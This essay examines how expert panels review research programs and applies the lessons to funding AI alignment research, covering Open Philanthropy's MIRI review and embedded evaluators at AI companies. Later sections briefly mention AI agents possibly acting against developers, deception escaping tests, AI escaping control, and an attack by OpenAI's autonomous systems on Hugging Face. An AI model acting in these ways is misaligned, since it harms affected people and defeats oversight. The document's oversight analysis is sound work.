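Because the two want different verdicts, points on which they agree deserve extra weight. If a critic of gas-based forecasting accepts that the instruments are accurate, the panel probably needn't spend another day on them. But the two may share a mistaken assumption, so someone from outside the field should read the opinions too.

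An outsider can often rerun a project's analysis from its original data and code in a few days. Repeating the experiment takes far longer and may require one of the few laboratories with the right equipment, and that laboratory could belong to a rival. The panel should therefore randomly choose which analyses to rerun, and reserve full repeats of experiments for the results that matter most to its verdict.

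Suppose 80% of sound results would hold up when repeated, compared with 10% of unsound ones. If half of all results are sound, a successful repeat raises the chance that a particular result is sound to 89%, compared with 60% after praise from the grantee in the earlier example. A few repeats give weaker evidence about the program as a whole. If the panel reruns ten of forty analyses and eight hold up, the share of all forty that would hold up could plausibly be from 50% to 95%.

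The foundation can test a forecasting method on gas records that its developers have never seen, even though nobody can repeat an eruption. The developers and a critic should agree beforehand on which records to use, how early a warning must come and how many false alarms are acceptable. Otherwise either side can explain away a result it dislikes by saying that the volcano was unusual or the eruption was easy to forecast.

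## Reaching a verdict and getting a reply

After reading the evidence, the panel has to write a report that all its members will sign, often within a few days. Outsiders rarely see this process. Liv Langfeldt, who studies research policy in Oslo, has watched grant panels at work and analyzed how panels evaluate existing research.

### How panels settle on a text

Langfeldt (2004), in *Expert panels evaluating research*, examined six international evaluations of Norwegian research, which are more like program reviews than grant competitions are. The members of each panel had little expertise in common, divided up most of the work, and interacted little as a group. Langfeldt thought that who was chosen and how they organized their work may have determined the conclusions. She also believed that these weaknesses are inherent in using expert panels to guide national research policy. That is a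 broad claim to base on six cases from one country.

This could happen elsewhere, though. If a panel of eight divides forty projects by topic, each member reads about five and drafts a page on them. Anyone who wants to dispute that page has to read the same five projects first, and hardly anyone has time. Each page therefore gives one member's opinion, even though the report is published under all eight names.

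Members also have social reasons not to object. Funders usually expect a panel to reach unanimous conclusions, and *Researchers as evaluators* (Langfeldt and Kyvik, 2010) describes grant panels avoiding conflict by deferring to whoever has the strongest record on the subject. This is often sensible, because that person probably knows best. But in a small field she may well belong to the same school of thought as the grantees, and the panel adopts her leaning when the others defer to her.

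The NIH's procedure adds some formal pressure to conform. *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how three assigned reviewers present each application and announce their final scores. The other members then score it privately, but mostly within the range set by those three, because anyone who goes outside it is expected to say so.

Langfeldt's other study covers grant panels at the Research Council of Norway in 1997 and 1998. She observed panel meetings, read 619 applications from ten fields with their reviews, and interviewed 25 members. *The Decision-Making Constraints and Processes of Grant Peer Review* (Langfeldt, 2022, a reprint of her 2001 article) reports that written guidelines had little effect on what panels cared about, and that the rating scale, the budget and the voting method mattered more. The medical panels, for example,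 had detailed criteria for judging the project description but gave more weight to applicants' past work. The council has since changed its procedures, but this is still one of the few studies based on watching panels directly.

In her example of the effect of voting, three members, X, Y and Z, can fund three of six proposals. X ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f. Y ranks them b, d, e, a, f, c, and Z ranks them f, b, e, d, c, a.

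| Method | Proposals funded |
|---|---|
| Each member votes for three, and X's favorite gets the last place because X has had only one choice funded | b, e, a |
| Each member names one | a, b, f |
| The panel votes on eliminating f, then c, then a, by majority | b, d, e |

Only proposal b is funded under every method. When each member names one proposal, the panel funds a and f, though each was ranked last by another member. Elimination favors proposals that nobody strongly dislikes. Langfeldt saw panels improvise mixtures of these methods without saying why they chose one over another.

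A panel drafting a joint report will probably cut any sentence that several members dislike. If each of twelve members has one serious criticism that the others don't share, the published report may contain none of these criticisms.

Criticisms that stay in the report often get weaker as it is revised. Suppose the first draft on the volcano program reads, "Four of the seven forecasting methods failed on records their developers had not seen." A grantee points out that one of the volcanoes was unusual, someone else worries about the tone, and the chair wants to finish on time. The final version reads, "Several methods would benefit from further validation." Everyone can sign that sentence, but it would also be true if all seven methods had worked.

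Discussion has benefits too. In one meeting that Langfeldt watched, the chair thought an applicant had not justified her project. A new member disagreed, another member supported him, and the panel funded the project.

How much discussion changes an application's marks depends partly on the chair. Langfeldt compared two medical panels. The one that relied mainly on average marks changed the average for 34% of applications after discussion, while the one whose chair could adjust marks changed it for 48%. Many such changes don't affect whether a proposal is funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

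### Whether another panel would agree

The best-known test is by Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), who took 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 refused in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A second set of reviewers then judged the proposals by mail. The team ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of reviewers' average scores, and counted a reversal when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.

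They found reversals for about 25% of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have reversed 50%, so the result was halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and its author, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this exaggerated. The two sets of average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, which he considered respectable, and counting reversals only restated those correlations more dramatically. NSF's program officers also read the reviewers' comments, so nobody knows what they would have decided with the second set of reviews. Each proposal had only about four reviewers per set, and more reviewers would have brought the averages closer together.

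A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much closer. If r is the correlation between two groups of four reviewers, and each group becomes k times as large, then:

Expected correlation = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Independent reviewers in each group | Expected correlation |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27–0.33 |
| 2 | 0.43–0.49 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.66 (observed) |
| 8 | 0.75–0.80 |
| 12 | 0.82–0.85 |

The formula assumes that reviewers judge independently. Two panels of twelve would rank projects quite similarly if every member read every project. But if eleven members defer to one specialist on each topic, the table's top row is a better guide than its bottom row.

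Pier and colleagues studied reviewers who did meet. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them among four panels of 8 to 12. A retired NIH officer chose 25 real cancer research applications, and the researchers disguised the applicants' identities. Each reviewer assessed six applications in advance. The panels then discussed the stronger half of their applications for about 15 minutes each, as an NIH panel would.

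After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more, but the four panels agreed less with one another, although the team had expected discussion to bring them closer together. For example, two panels might each start with scores of 2, 4 and 6 for the same application, an average of 4. After discussion, the first panel's scores might all be close to 3 and the second's close to 5, so each panel would look more certain even though their averages had moved apart.

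Pier and colleagues attribute much of this to "score calibration talk", in which reviewers tell one another what a score should mean. The NIH's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a word such as "outstanding" for each number. The NIH deliberately leaves those words vague, so each panel works out its own standard. In 2018 the same group reported no agreement between individual reviewers scoring the same proposals, according to UW–Madison.

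The choice of applications probably made agreement look worse than it usually is. The NIH had funded 16 of the 25 at the first attempt and later funded revised versions of the rest, so reviewers had no hopeless proposals to agree on. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships and training grants, found high agreement among the experts (usually three) on each proposal, both before and after they met.

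A funder probably can't remove disagreement just by recruiting a different kind of reviewer. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another had mostly small effects.

All these studies concern proposals. In a program review, the panel applies the standard it has settled on to every project, so the effect of that standard, like that of a shared leaning, doesn't average out. The difference between "excellent" and "good" in a report may therefore reflect how that panel came to use the words.

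Some parts of a panel's verdict are more reliable than others. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. This difference depends partly on where the cutoff for "fundable" falls, since the pairs' actual scores differed more for poor applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that panels rank applications best at the very top and in the lower-to-middle range, and poorly near the usual funding cutoff. If the same holds for finished work, a reader can give some weight to a panel's list of clear failures, but very little to its ranking of the projects in the middle.

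A funder could test its verdict by having each half of the panel judge the same ten projects separately before the two halves meet. The volcano panel has four gas specialists, so each half could have two, with one grantee in each. If the halves disagree, the report should describe the disagreement. As Harnad argued, scientists can disagree for good reasons, and a funder needs to know when a question is still open.

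### Whether panels are too kind

According to 2017 slides for the National Science Board, COVs' most common comments include praise for the process and the staff and requests for more money. A skeptic could reasonably suspect that the visitors were being kind to colleagues.

The praise may also be accurate. If NSF runs a sound process, every committee that inspects it should say so. But a list of common comments doesn't help a reader tell whether the programs are good or the committees are lenient.

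The request for money is more suspicious, because panels elsewhere make it too. Langfeldt and Kyvik describe evaluators of research programs and fields who recommended more money for fundamental research on topics scientists choose themselves, and interpret this as scientists protecting their independence. Some of these programs may be short of money, but scientists have a reason to ask either way. A panel that wants a larger budget should at least explain what the extra money would buy and what the funder could cut to pay for it.

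Defenders of COVs reply that the visits have also prompted changes, such as earlier guidance for reviewers. The National Science Board's *Committee on Oversight 2020*, a set of slides, lists resolutions to change reviewer training and to add experts on benefit to society to COVs. Visitors had long complained that people misunderstood the benefit-to-society criterion, so their complaints may have contributed to these resolutions.

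Both sides could be right, because COVs can give useful advice on procedure and still judge the program as a whole too gently. Visitors risk little by asking NSF to train reviewers better, whereas advice to halve the program would hurt people they know.

A funder could measure how lenient a panel is about procedure by asking an auditor from outside the field to read the same files. If the auditor finds 15 files without proper reasons for the decision and the panel mentioned only five, the panel was either lenient or careless. Measuring how lenient the panel is about the science is much harder, because the auditor would need the same expertise as the panel.

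### From draft to published report

At DOE, the program's staff may check a COV's draft for confidential information and factual errors, such as a wrong count of proposals. But this also lets the people under review argue about wording before anyone else has seen the draft, and judgments are easily confused with facts. If the draft calls a group of reviewers poorly qualified, staff could "correct" it by pointing out that the reviewers all had doctorates. The panel should ask for corrections in writing and publish the ones it accepts.

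The COV's chair then sends the draft to the chair of the advisory committee. Under the DOE Office of Science guidance, no other committee member may have it before the public meeting unless DOE also releases it to the public. If DOE doesn't, most of the people who have to debate the report will first see it at the meeting, which limits them to fairly obvious questions. This matters more now that the merged committee has so few specialists in each field.

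Once the committee has accepted the report, DOE publishes it after any briefings that the director of the Office of Science requests.

The National Academies check drafts more thoroughly. Outside experts, whose names the committee doesn't know, assess whether the draft answers the charge without going beyond it, whether the evidence supports each conclusion, and whether the tone is impartial. A volunteer called a review monitor judges whether the committee has dealt adequately with the experts' comments. The sponsor doesn't get the report until this process is finished, so it can't soften a draft.

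Review of a committee's draft report is a good defense against unsupported claims but a weaker one against omissions, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the committee's evidence may not notice that a criticism is missing. In a small field, the reviewers also come from the same small group of people as the committee and the grantees. The Academies keep drafts and review comments confidential even after publication, so readers can't tell whether the review sharpened a finding or weakened it.

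A foundation could copy the useful part cheaply by sending its draft report to two outside readers, one of them a critic of the program. It should ask each reader which claims lack evidence and which problems they expected to find in the report but didn't.

### What happens to the recommendations

The head of the program under review writes DOE's reply, typically within 30 working days after the committee approves the report. More senior officials approve the reply, and DOE posts it beside the report. The program also presents its reply at a later public meeting. NSF's procedure was similar when its directorates still had advisory committees. According to NSF's budget text for fiscal year 2017, all COV reports and replies went to the parent committee and the agency's director, and NSF posted them online.

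An agency can reply to a committee's recommendations on time without acting on them. In 2023 a committee of visitors for NSF's marine geology and geophysics programs asked NSF to add a paragraph from the National Science Board to the letter that invites reviewers. NSF replied that it would "discuss" the potential merits of doing so. It could keep that promise by holding one meeting, without changing the letter. It would have been more useful to promise the new letter by a certain date, or to refuse and explain why.

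There is little evidence on whether agencies carry out the recommendations they accept. The only evidence in the 2003 audit was NSF managers' word that they had acted on 60% of the recommendations checked, and no later audit seems to have repeated the count.

DOE lets each new COV examine what the program did about the previous committee's recommendations. The check is sensible but may come five years later, when the manager who made the promises has moved to another job. The guidance also lists it as a topic that a COV "can" cover, so a busy panel might skip it.

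Repeated complaints also suggest that a problem hasn't been fixed. The 2017 list included widespread confusion about NSF's criterion on benefit to society, and in 2022 the biology visitors still found reviewers who addressed it in one sentence. NSF either hadn't acted on the complaint or had acted without success.

A foundation could publish a short table a year after the review, listing each recommendation, the person responsible, what they did and where readers can see the result. The table should include the recommendations the foundation rejected, because panels sometimes give bad advice, and a funder that feels obliged to accept everything will probably accept it in vague terms.

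### Practices that help in a small field

Each member should write down a score for the program, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's opinion. In *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet*, Roumbanis (2015) found signs of anchoring in panels at the Swedish Research Council, where judgments stayed close to a number someone had already proposed. He linked this to the grading scales and the effort to reach consensus. In a small field, the first number is likely to come from a specialist with ties to the program.

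Members should still be free to change their minds, since some will learn something from the discussion. The panel can publish the scores from before and after the meeting, without names. If three of twelve members called the program technically sound before the meeting and nine did afterward, readers can look in the report for whatever persuaded the other six. It might be a set of calibration data or just the word of one respected colleague.

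A panel member who still disagrees with the final report should be able to add a signed page explaining why. The signature lets readers take the member's ties into account. *Evaluation report Division of Mental and Physical Health*, a recent Norwegian report by the Evaluation Committee for the Institute Sector, states that all members agreed with its assessments, conclusions and recommendations, but readers can't tell whether they agreed from the start or gave in.

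Signing a dissent is risky because the other panel members may review the dissenter's next proposal, so a junior researcher could reasonably stay quiet. The chair could offer to print an unsigned minority view, along with the number of members who hold it and any ties they have to the program. On a very small panel, though, everyone will guess who wrote it.

A panel can state how confident it is in each finding and what evidence it checked. "The sensors are reliable" could mean that three people checked the calibration records, or that one person had heard the sensors were good. The panel could instead write, "We are about 80% confident that the sensors meet their stated accuracy. Two members checked the records of six projects out of fifteen, and neither has ties to those projects." The 80% figure is only a judgment, but the details of who checked what give readers some idea of how much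 to trust it. They also show which topics one specialist judged alone.

### Signs of a captured review

A review is captured when its verdict serves people with a stake in the program rather than the funder's need to know how good it is. Those people may be grantees or staff who want the program to continue, or officials who want to close it. In medicine, *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* warns that organizers can fill an expert panel with people who favor one position, and that strong advocacy can bias a panel even when no money is involved. The danger is greatest when the panel hasn't reviewed the evidence systematically.

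Several signs are visible in a published report:

- The praise names no projects, numbers or comparisons, and would fit almost any program.
- All the criticisms are about paperwork or a lack of money.
- The main recommendation would benefit the members' own laboratories.
- The examples of success are the ones that staff supplied.
- No known critic of the program served on the panel or gave evidence.
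- The previous panel's recommendations have disappeared without explanation.

A review captured by the program's opponents may describe the failures in detail, leave out the successes, and recommend closure without assessing what would be lost. The panel's members may also have said publicly, before the review began, that the program should end.

None of these signs is proof, because a program may deserve to be praised or closed. A panel may also lack a critic because the only two were ill or busy. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if the funder won't explain how it chose the members.

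The members' first written scores are better evidence, if someone outside the program has kept them. If eight of twelve members privately rated the program mediocre and the report calls it "outstanding", the funder should ask the members what happened in between.

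## Reviewing a program of AI alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. This work is hard for a panel to review because the field is small, researchers often move between employers within it, and they disagree about what would count as progress.

### A small and closely connected field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 on related work such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The field has probably grown since 2025, but its researchers are spread over many approaches. Some study how neural networks work internally, others look for ways to detect when a model misbehaves, and a few work on mathematical theories of reasoning.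 If the 600 were divided equally among twelve approaches, each would have fifty people.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute started a fund of about £15 million the same year, with Anthropic among its partners. AI companies also employ many of the researchers, so one company can employ a researcher, back her friends' grants and make the models she studies.

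The careers of four researchers who advised Open Philanthropy in 2016 show how people in the field move between organizations. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah later helped found Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, a nonprofit that also tests AI models. METR now evaluates Anthropic, and both METR and Transluce have agreements to evaluate OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, joined Anthropic in 2025.

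Social ties can also create conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. That may be right, but the same rules would exclude a large part of the field. METR also disclosed more than most conflict-of-interest forms would have required, since few of them cover shared office space.

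### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000. MIRI had been working on "Agent Foundations", a set of mathematical problems about how an ideal reasoner should behave. It doubted that advanced AI could be made safe without more principled theory than machine learning then offered. Open Philanthropy found the work especially hard to evaluate because it didn't fit neatly into any academic subject and few people clearly had the background to judge it.

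MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have worked on with MIRI.

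Two of the four advisers read each of four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Three of the papers had two outside readers each, and one had a single reader because it was hard to find anyone with the right background. That makes seven assignments for eight people, which Open Philanthropy didn't explain. No outsider reviewed the remaining result, on "logical induction", because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, and both wrote reviews.

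Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers and staff met for a day to discuss quality and relevance.

Open Philanthropy in effect split the charge. The outside academics helped judge how much progress MIRI had made, while the advisers judged both progress and whether the research would reduce the risks from advanced AI. A professor of logic could therefore assess a theorem without deciding whether AI might be dangerous. The drawback was that only people close to the funder judged the research's relevance.

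Those advisers also had an intellectual stake in the answer. MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant that all four had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together. That paper set out a different research agenda, based on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work on it. At the time Amodei worked at OpenAI, Olah at Google Brain, Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed Christiano's possible collaborations with MIRI but didn't mention the joint paper. Most conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't have required it to, because they treat a rival research agenda as a bias rather than a conflict of interest.

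#### What the readers concluded

The academics and the advisers mostly agreed that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. However, the only outside reader of one paper thought few computer scientists could have written it, and another paper got very mixed reviews. One summary of the advisers' discussion compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student would produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

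The advisers disagreed more about relevance. Most doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, but some thought versions of the research could be valuable. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are all based on deep learning, so that scenario was at least a sensible one to consider.

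Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. But he may also have worked with MIRI, and a skeptic could attribute his optimism to that. One adviser and five papers are too few to separate expertise from favoritism, which Li was able to do by comparing thousands of NIH applications.

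Before the reviews came in, MIRI had also predicted that readers were unlikely to be impressed without a much longer exchange, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose the chance of a negative review was 80% if MIRI had made little progress and 60% if it had made a lot. A funder that thought these equally likely should then lower its estimate that MIRI had made a lot of progress only from 50% to 43% after a negative review. MIRI had an interest in making this argument, and any weak research group could make it too. Still, Open Philanthropy took it seriously enough to publish the predictions, and said it saw no compelling alternative way to answer the question.

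#### The decision and what followed

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It had "strong" reservations about the research, but it valued MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem and its unusual way of thinking, and it recognized that the reviewers might be wrong. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. That was fair to a small organization, but it makes the size of the grant a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy thought of the research.

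It published its reasoning and anonymous versions of most of the reviews after letting MIRI staff read the account. MIRI called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable but was more confident than they were in two of the papers, because these had led directly to logical induction.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy made a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in more depth, but it acted sooner mainly because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI because it had already made several other grants in the area. It remained skeptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

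One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence if a funder has been looking for one. If each of ten distinguished researchers has a 10% chance of loving a piece of work regardless of its merit, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. But Open Philanthropy was betting that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable, which didn't require the typical expert to be impressed. For that kind of bet, one excellent judge's opinion may matter more than the average opinion. Open Philanthropy's argument would have been easier to assess if it had said how many distinguished researchers it had asked.

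In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. This time a committee investigated the grant, and Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as before. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's pessimism covered the whole field, so the move doesn't show that the 2016 reviewers were right about the mathematics.

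The 2016 review was unusually thorough and candid for a private funder, but its weakest point was timing. The result that later changed Open Philanthropy's mind was one of the five, but no outsider could read it yet. Waiting a few months might have led to a different first decision.

### Arb Research on AI Safety Camp

A later evaluation, of AI Safety Camp, barely addressed research quality. The camp puts newcomers into small teams, each with a research mentor, for a short project. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact, and Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published the results in January 2024.

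They reasoned that such short projects were unlikely to produce much important research, so the camp's main contribution was bringing people into the field. They surveyed past participants, tracked what became of them, and estimated that 5% to 10% had plausibly become safety researchers because of the camp. That came to roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. For comparison, they estimated from another funder's grants that training one researcher for a year cost about $53,000.

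An outsider can do most of this without understanding any alignment papers, which is an advantage in a small field. The hard part is estimating what share of participants became researchers only because of the camp, since former participants don't really know and may feel grateful to it. The estimated cost per new researcher is also sensitive to this share. The published figures imply a cost of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so if the true share were 2%, each new researcher would have cost $60,000 to $75,000 and the camp would no longer look cheap.

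Arb disclosed that the organizers had commissioned the study. They had an obvious interest in a good result, but they may also have been the only people willing to pay for the study. A funder of sixty research grants would need to know whether the field needed the new researchers and whether their work was any good, and a count of them can't show either.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators assess models and safety practices, not research programs. They might find that a company's tests miss deceptive behavior, for example, but nobody has asked them whether four years of alignment grants were worth the money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is typical. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers'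 intentions.

The terms of these arrangements are still useful to anyone planning a program review because the evaluators, like review panels, depend on the organization under review for access, and much of what they see is confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

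| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with pre-approved staff |
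| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models | Two reports, which can't use what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

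The terms for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The other terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and statements by Apollo and OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

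Anthropic gives METR more access than OpenAI gives its assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

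Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A reader who learns that a company has "independent evaluators" therefore needs to check what each one can see.

METR's first results under the new terms show how much redaction can matter even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that evidence had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly why, but can't check the reasoning.

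*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is a serious limitation. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgment. Readers of a financial audit can rely on standards that thousands of other auditors also apply. Alignment has no such standards yet, so an evaluator's verdict is less informative without the evidence behind it.

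**Freedom to publish.** In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement with Anthropic is decent evidence that METR can publish awkward findings. OpenAI's assessors had not published any results from their pilots by the end of November. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw but could also delay embarrassing news.

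All three assessors in the table can tell readers when redactions or other limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. Its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about redactions. A review panel could copy both provisions with almost no extra work.

The companies also differ in how they handle evaluators' conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI has a protocol for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and has to approve the individual staff. Goodfire, by contrast, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to Mowshowitz, who also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for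 more than $5 billion. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the relationship is not a good model for a funder looking for a neutral reviewer.

### A plan for sixty grants

Suppose a foundation spent $30 million on sixty alignment grants over four years and turned down another 180 applications. About a third of the grants went to interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models. Another third went to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it tries to misbehave, and the rest went to theory. The foundation now wants to know whether the program was any good and whether to run another.

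Its board appoints a chair from outside the field, and the chair chooses the other eight voting members. Three are alignment researchers, one from each approach. The six outsiders are:

- two machine learning researchers who have never worked on alignment, one of whom is the chair;
- a computer security specialist;
- a statistician;
- a former grants manager from another science;
- an official who decides which AI systems a hospital network may use.

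None of the nine has a current grant from the program or has applied for one in the past year. If the sixty grants support 180 people, excluding them leaves roughly 420 of the 600 researchers in McAleese's estimate, before removing recent applicants. The foundation can fill the panel under this rule, but it couldn't if it also excluded everyone who has written a paper with a grantee or shares an office with one.

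#### The questions

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the foundation handle applications fairly and competently? | The six outsiders; an alignment researcher checks whether the reviewers knew the subject |
| Is the funded work technically sound? | The three alignment researchers and the two machine learning researchers |
| How strong is the evidence for the risks the program was meant to reduce? | The six outsiders, after reading written arguments from both sides |
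| If those risks are real, how much would the funded work reduce them? | All nine |
| Was the program worth $30 million? | All nine |

The foundation splits the charge so that the three specialists spend their time on what only they can judge and don't decide whether the field's central worry is justified. This makes the report longer and less tidy. The answers could also conflict, for example if the panel finds excellent research on a risk that the outsiders consider remote.

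The third and fourth questions address the possibility that experts in adjacent fields reject the premises of alignment research. This problem hardly arises in volcano forecasting, because everyone accepts that volcanoes erupt. A machine learning researcher might be competent to check an alignment experiment but think it absurd that an AI system would ever work against its developers. If the panel asks her only whether the project was valuable, she will say no, and nobody will learn what she thought of the experiment.

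Suppose she puts the chance of a serious risk at 5%, while an alignment researcher puts it at 60%. Both think that if the risk is real, a particular project has a 10% chance of helping noticeably. Her estimates give the project a 0.5% chance of being useful, and his give it 6%. Asking for the two numbers separately shows that this twelvefold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about the risk.

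A panel that agrees to suppose the risk is real may, after two days, take it for granted without examining it. The plan therefore has a separate question about the evidence, on which the specialists don't vote. The chair should also recruit outsiders without asking whether they believe in the risk. Anyone who can't answer the fourth question sincerely can abstain from it and still read the files.

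Outsiders also have more evidence to examine than the academics who read MIRI's papers in 2016. For example, a security specialist can study the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which NPR says shook the AI field, without accepting anyone's theory about future machines. The attack doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. The panel should expect its members to finish with very different estimates, and it should publish the range instead of an average.

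#### Three specialists with votes

In 2016, advisers who had just published a different research agenda reviewed MIRI's theoretical work. The panel in this plan includes a theorist and two people who chose not to become theorists. In the technical review, each project has two alignment readers, one who uses its approach and one who doesn't, and one of the machine learning researchers. The reader who uses the approach is likely to notice how hard the work was, while the other alignment reader is more likely to ask whether it was worth doing.

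The three specialists on a nine-member panel can't decide a verdict alone, because they need at least two outsiders to agree with them. They probably won't vote together on most questions anyway. The exception is whether the field as a whole should get more money, since all three would benefit if it did. They should explain their views on that question and then abstain. If the remaining six members split evenly, the panel should say so in its report.

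With only three experts, the panel has just one for each approach. This breaks the DOE rule against relying on one person for a topic, and someone who works on one kind of interpretability may know little about another. An alignment researcher could also fairly complain that a panel with a two-thirds majority of outsiders will mistake difficult work for pointless work, much as MIRI predicted its reviewers would.

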